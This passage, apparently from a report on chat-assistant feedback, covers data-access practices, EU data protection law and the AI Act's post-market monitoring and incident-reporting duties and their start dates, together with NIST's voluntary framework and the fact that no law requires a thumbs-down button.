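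Within a company, restricting who sees conversations is usually better than relying on redaction. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* recommends controlling access and keeping less data. A team could let a few trained annotators read full conversations on a system that records every access, then delete the text and keep the verdicts. Grouping the logs by theme is enough if the team only needs to know which faults are common. Public release needs a stricter standard, because the team can't take back copies that others have made.

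### What laws and standards require

EU data protection law covers the personal data that ordinary chat assistants handle, including personal data in users' feedback, and the EU's AI Act leaves that law in force. Google cites its "legitimate interests" as the legal basis for using European users' chats to improve its models, and tells those users that they may have a right to object.

The AI Act also requires providers to monitor systems after sale, but only systems it classes as high-risk. Providers must collect and review experience from real use to find out whether anything needs correcting, according to the definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They must also report serious incidents, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment, education, migration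 and access to essential services among the high-risk fields, along with AI built into certain regulated products. A tool sold for ranking job applicants is probably high-risk, but a general assistant such as ChatGPT does not become high-risk merely because someone asks it about a job application, even if both run on the same model.

The starting date for monitoring is not entirely clear. The 2026 amendment moved the high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027 for systems in the listed fields and to August 2, 2028 for those in regulated products. But Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, a tracker of new rules, gives August 2, 2026 as the date when monitoring and incident reporting began for AI in some regulated products.

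The tracker's reading has a basis in the Act's structure, since the original proposal delayed only part of Chapter III and the monitoring duty is in Article 72, outside that chapter. However, the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in Chapter III, so it is unclear whom the duty could bind before those rules apply. A provider of such a product should get legal advice before relying on the later date.

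The law also leaves open what monitoring must look like. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans but no longer has to prescribe a single plan, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). A separate part of the Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. That duty covers the models behind the leading assistants, but a company can meet it without asking users to rate anything.

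In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises organizations to plan for monitoring after deployment, gather and evaluate input from users, and give people a way to report problems. The framework offers little practical help with designing feedback tools. Frik and colleagues found no official standard for making these tools easy to find, clear, private and useful to the people who receive the reports.

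A company that makes an ordinary chat assistant and serves users in the EU must handle personal data in feedback lawfully. However, neither the AI Act's monitoring duty nor NIST's framework requires it to provide a thumbs-down button.
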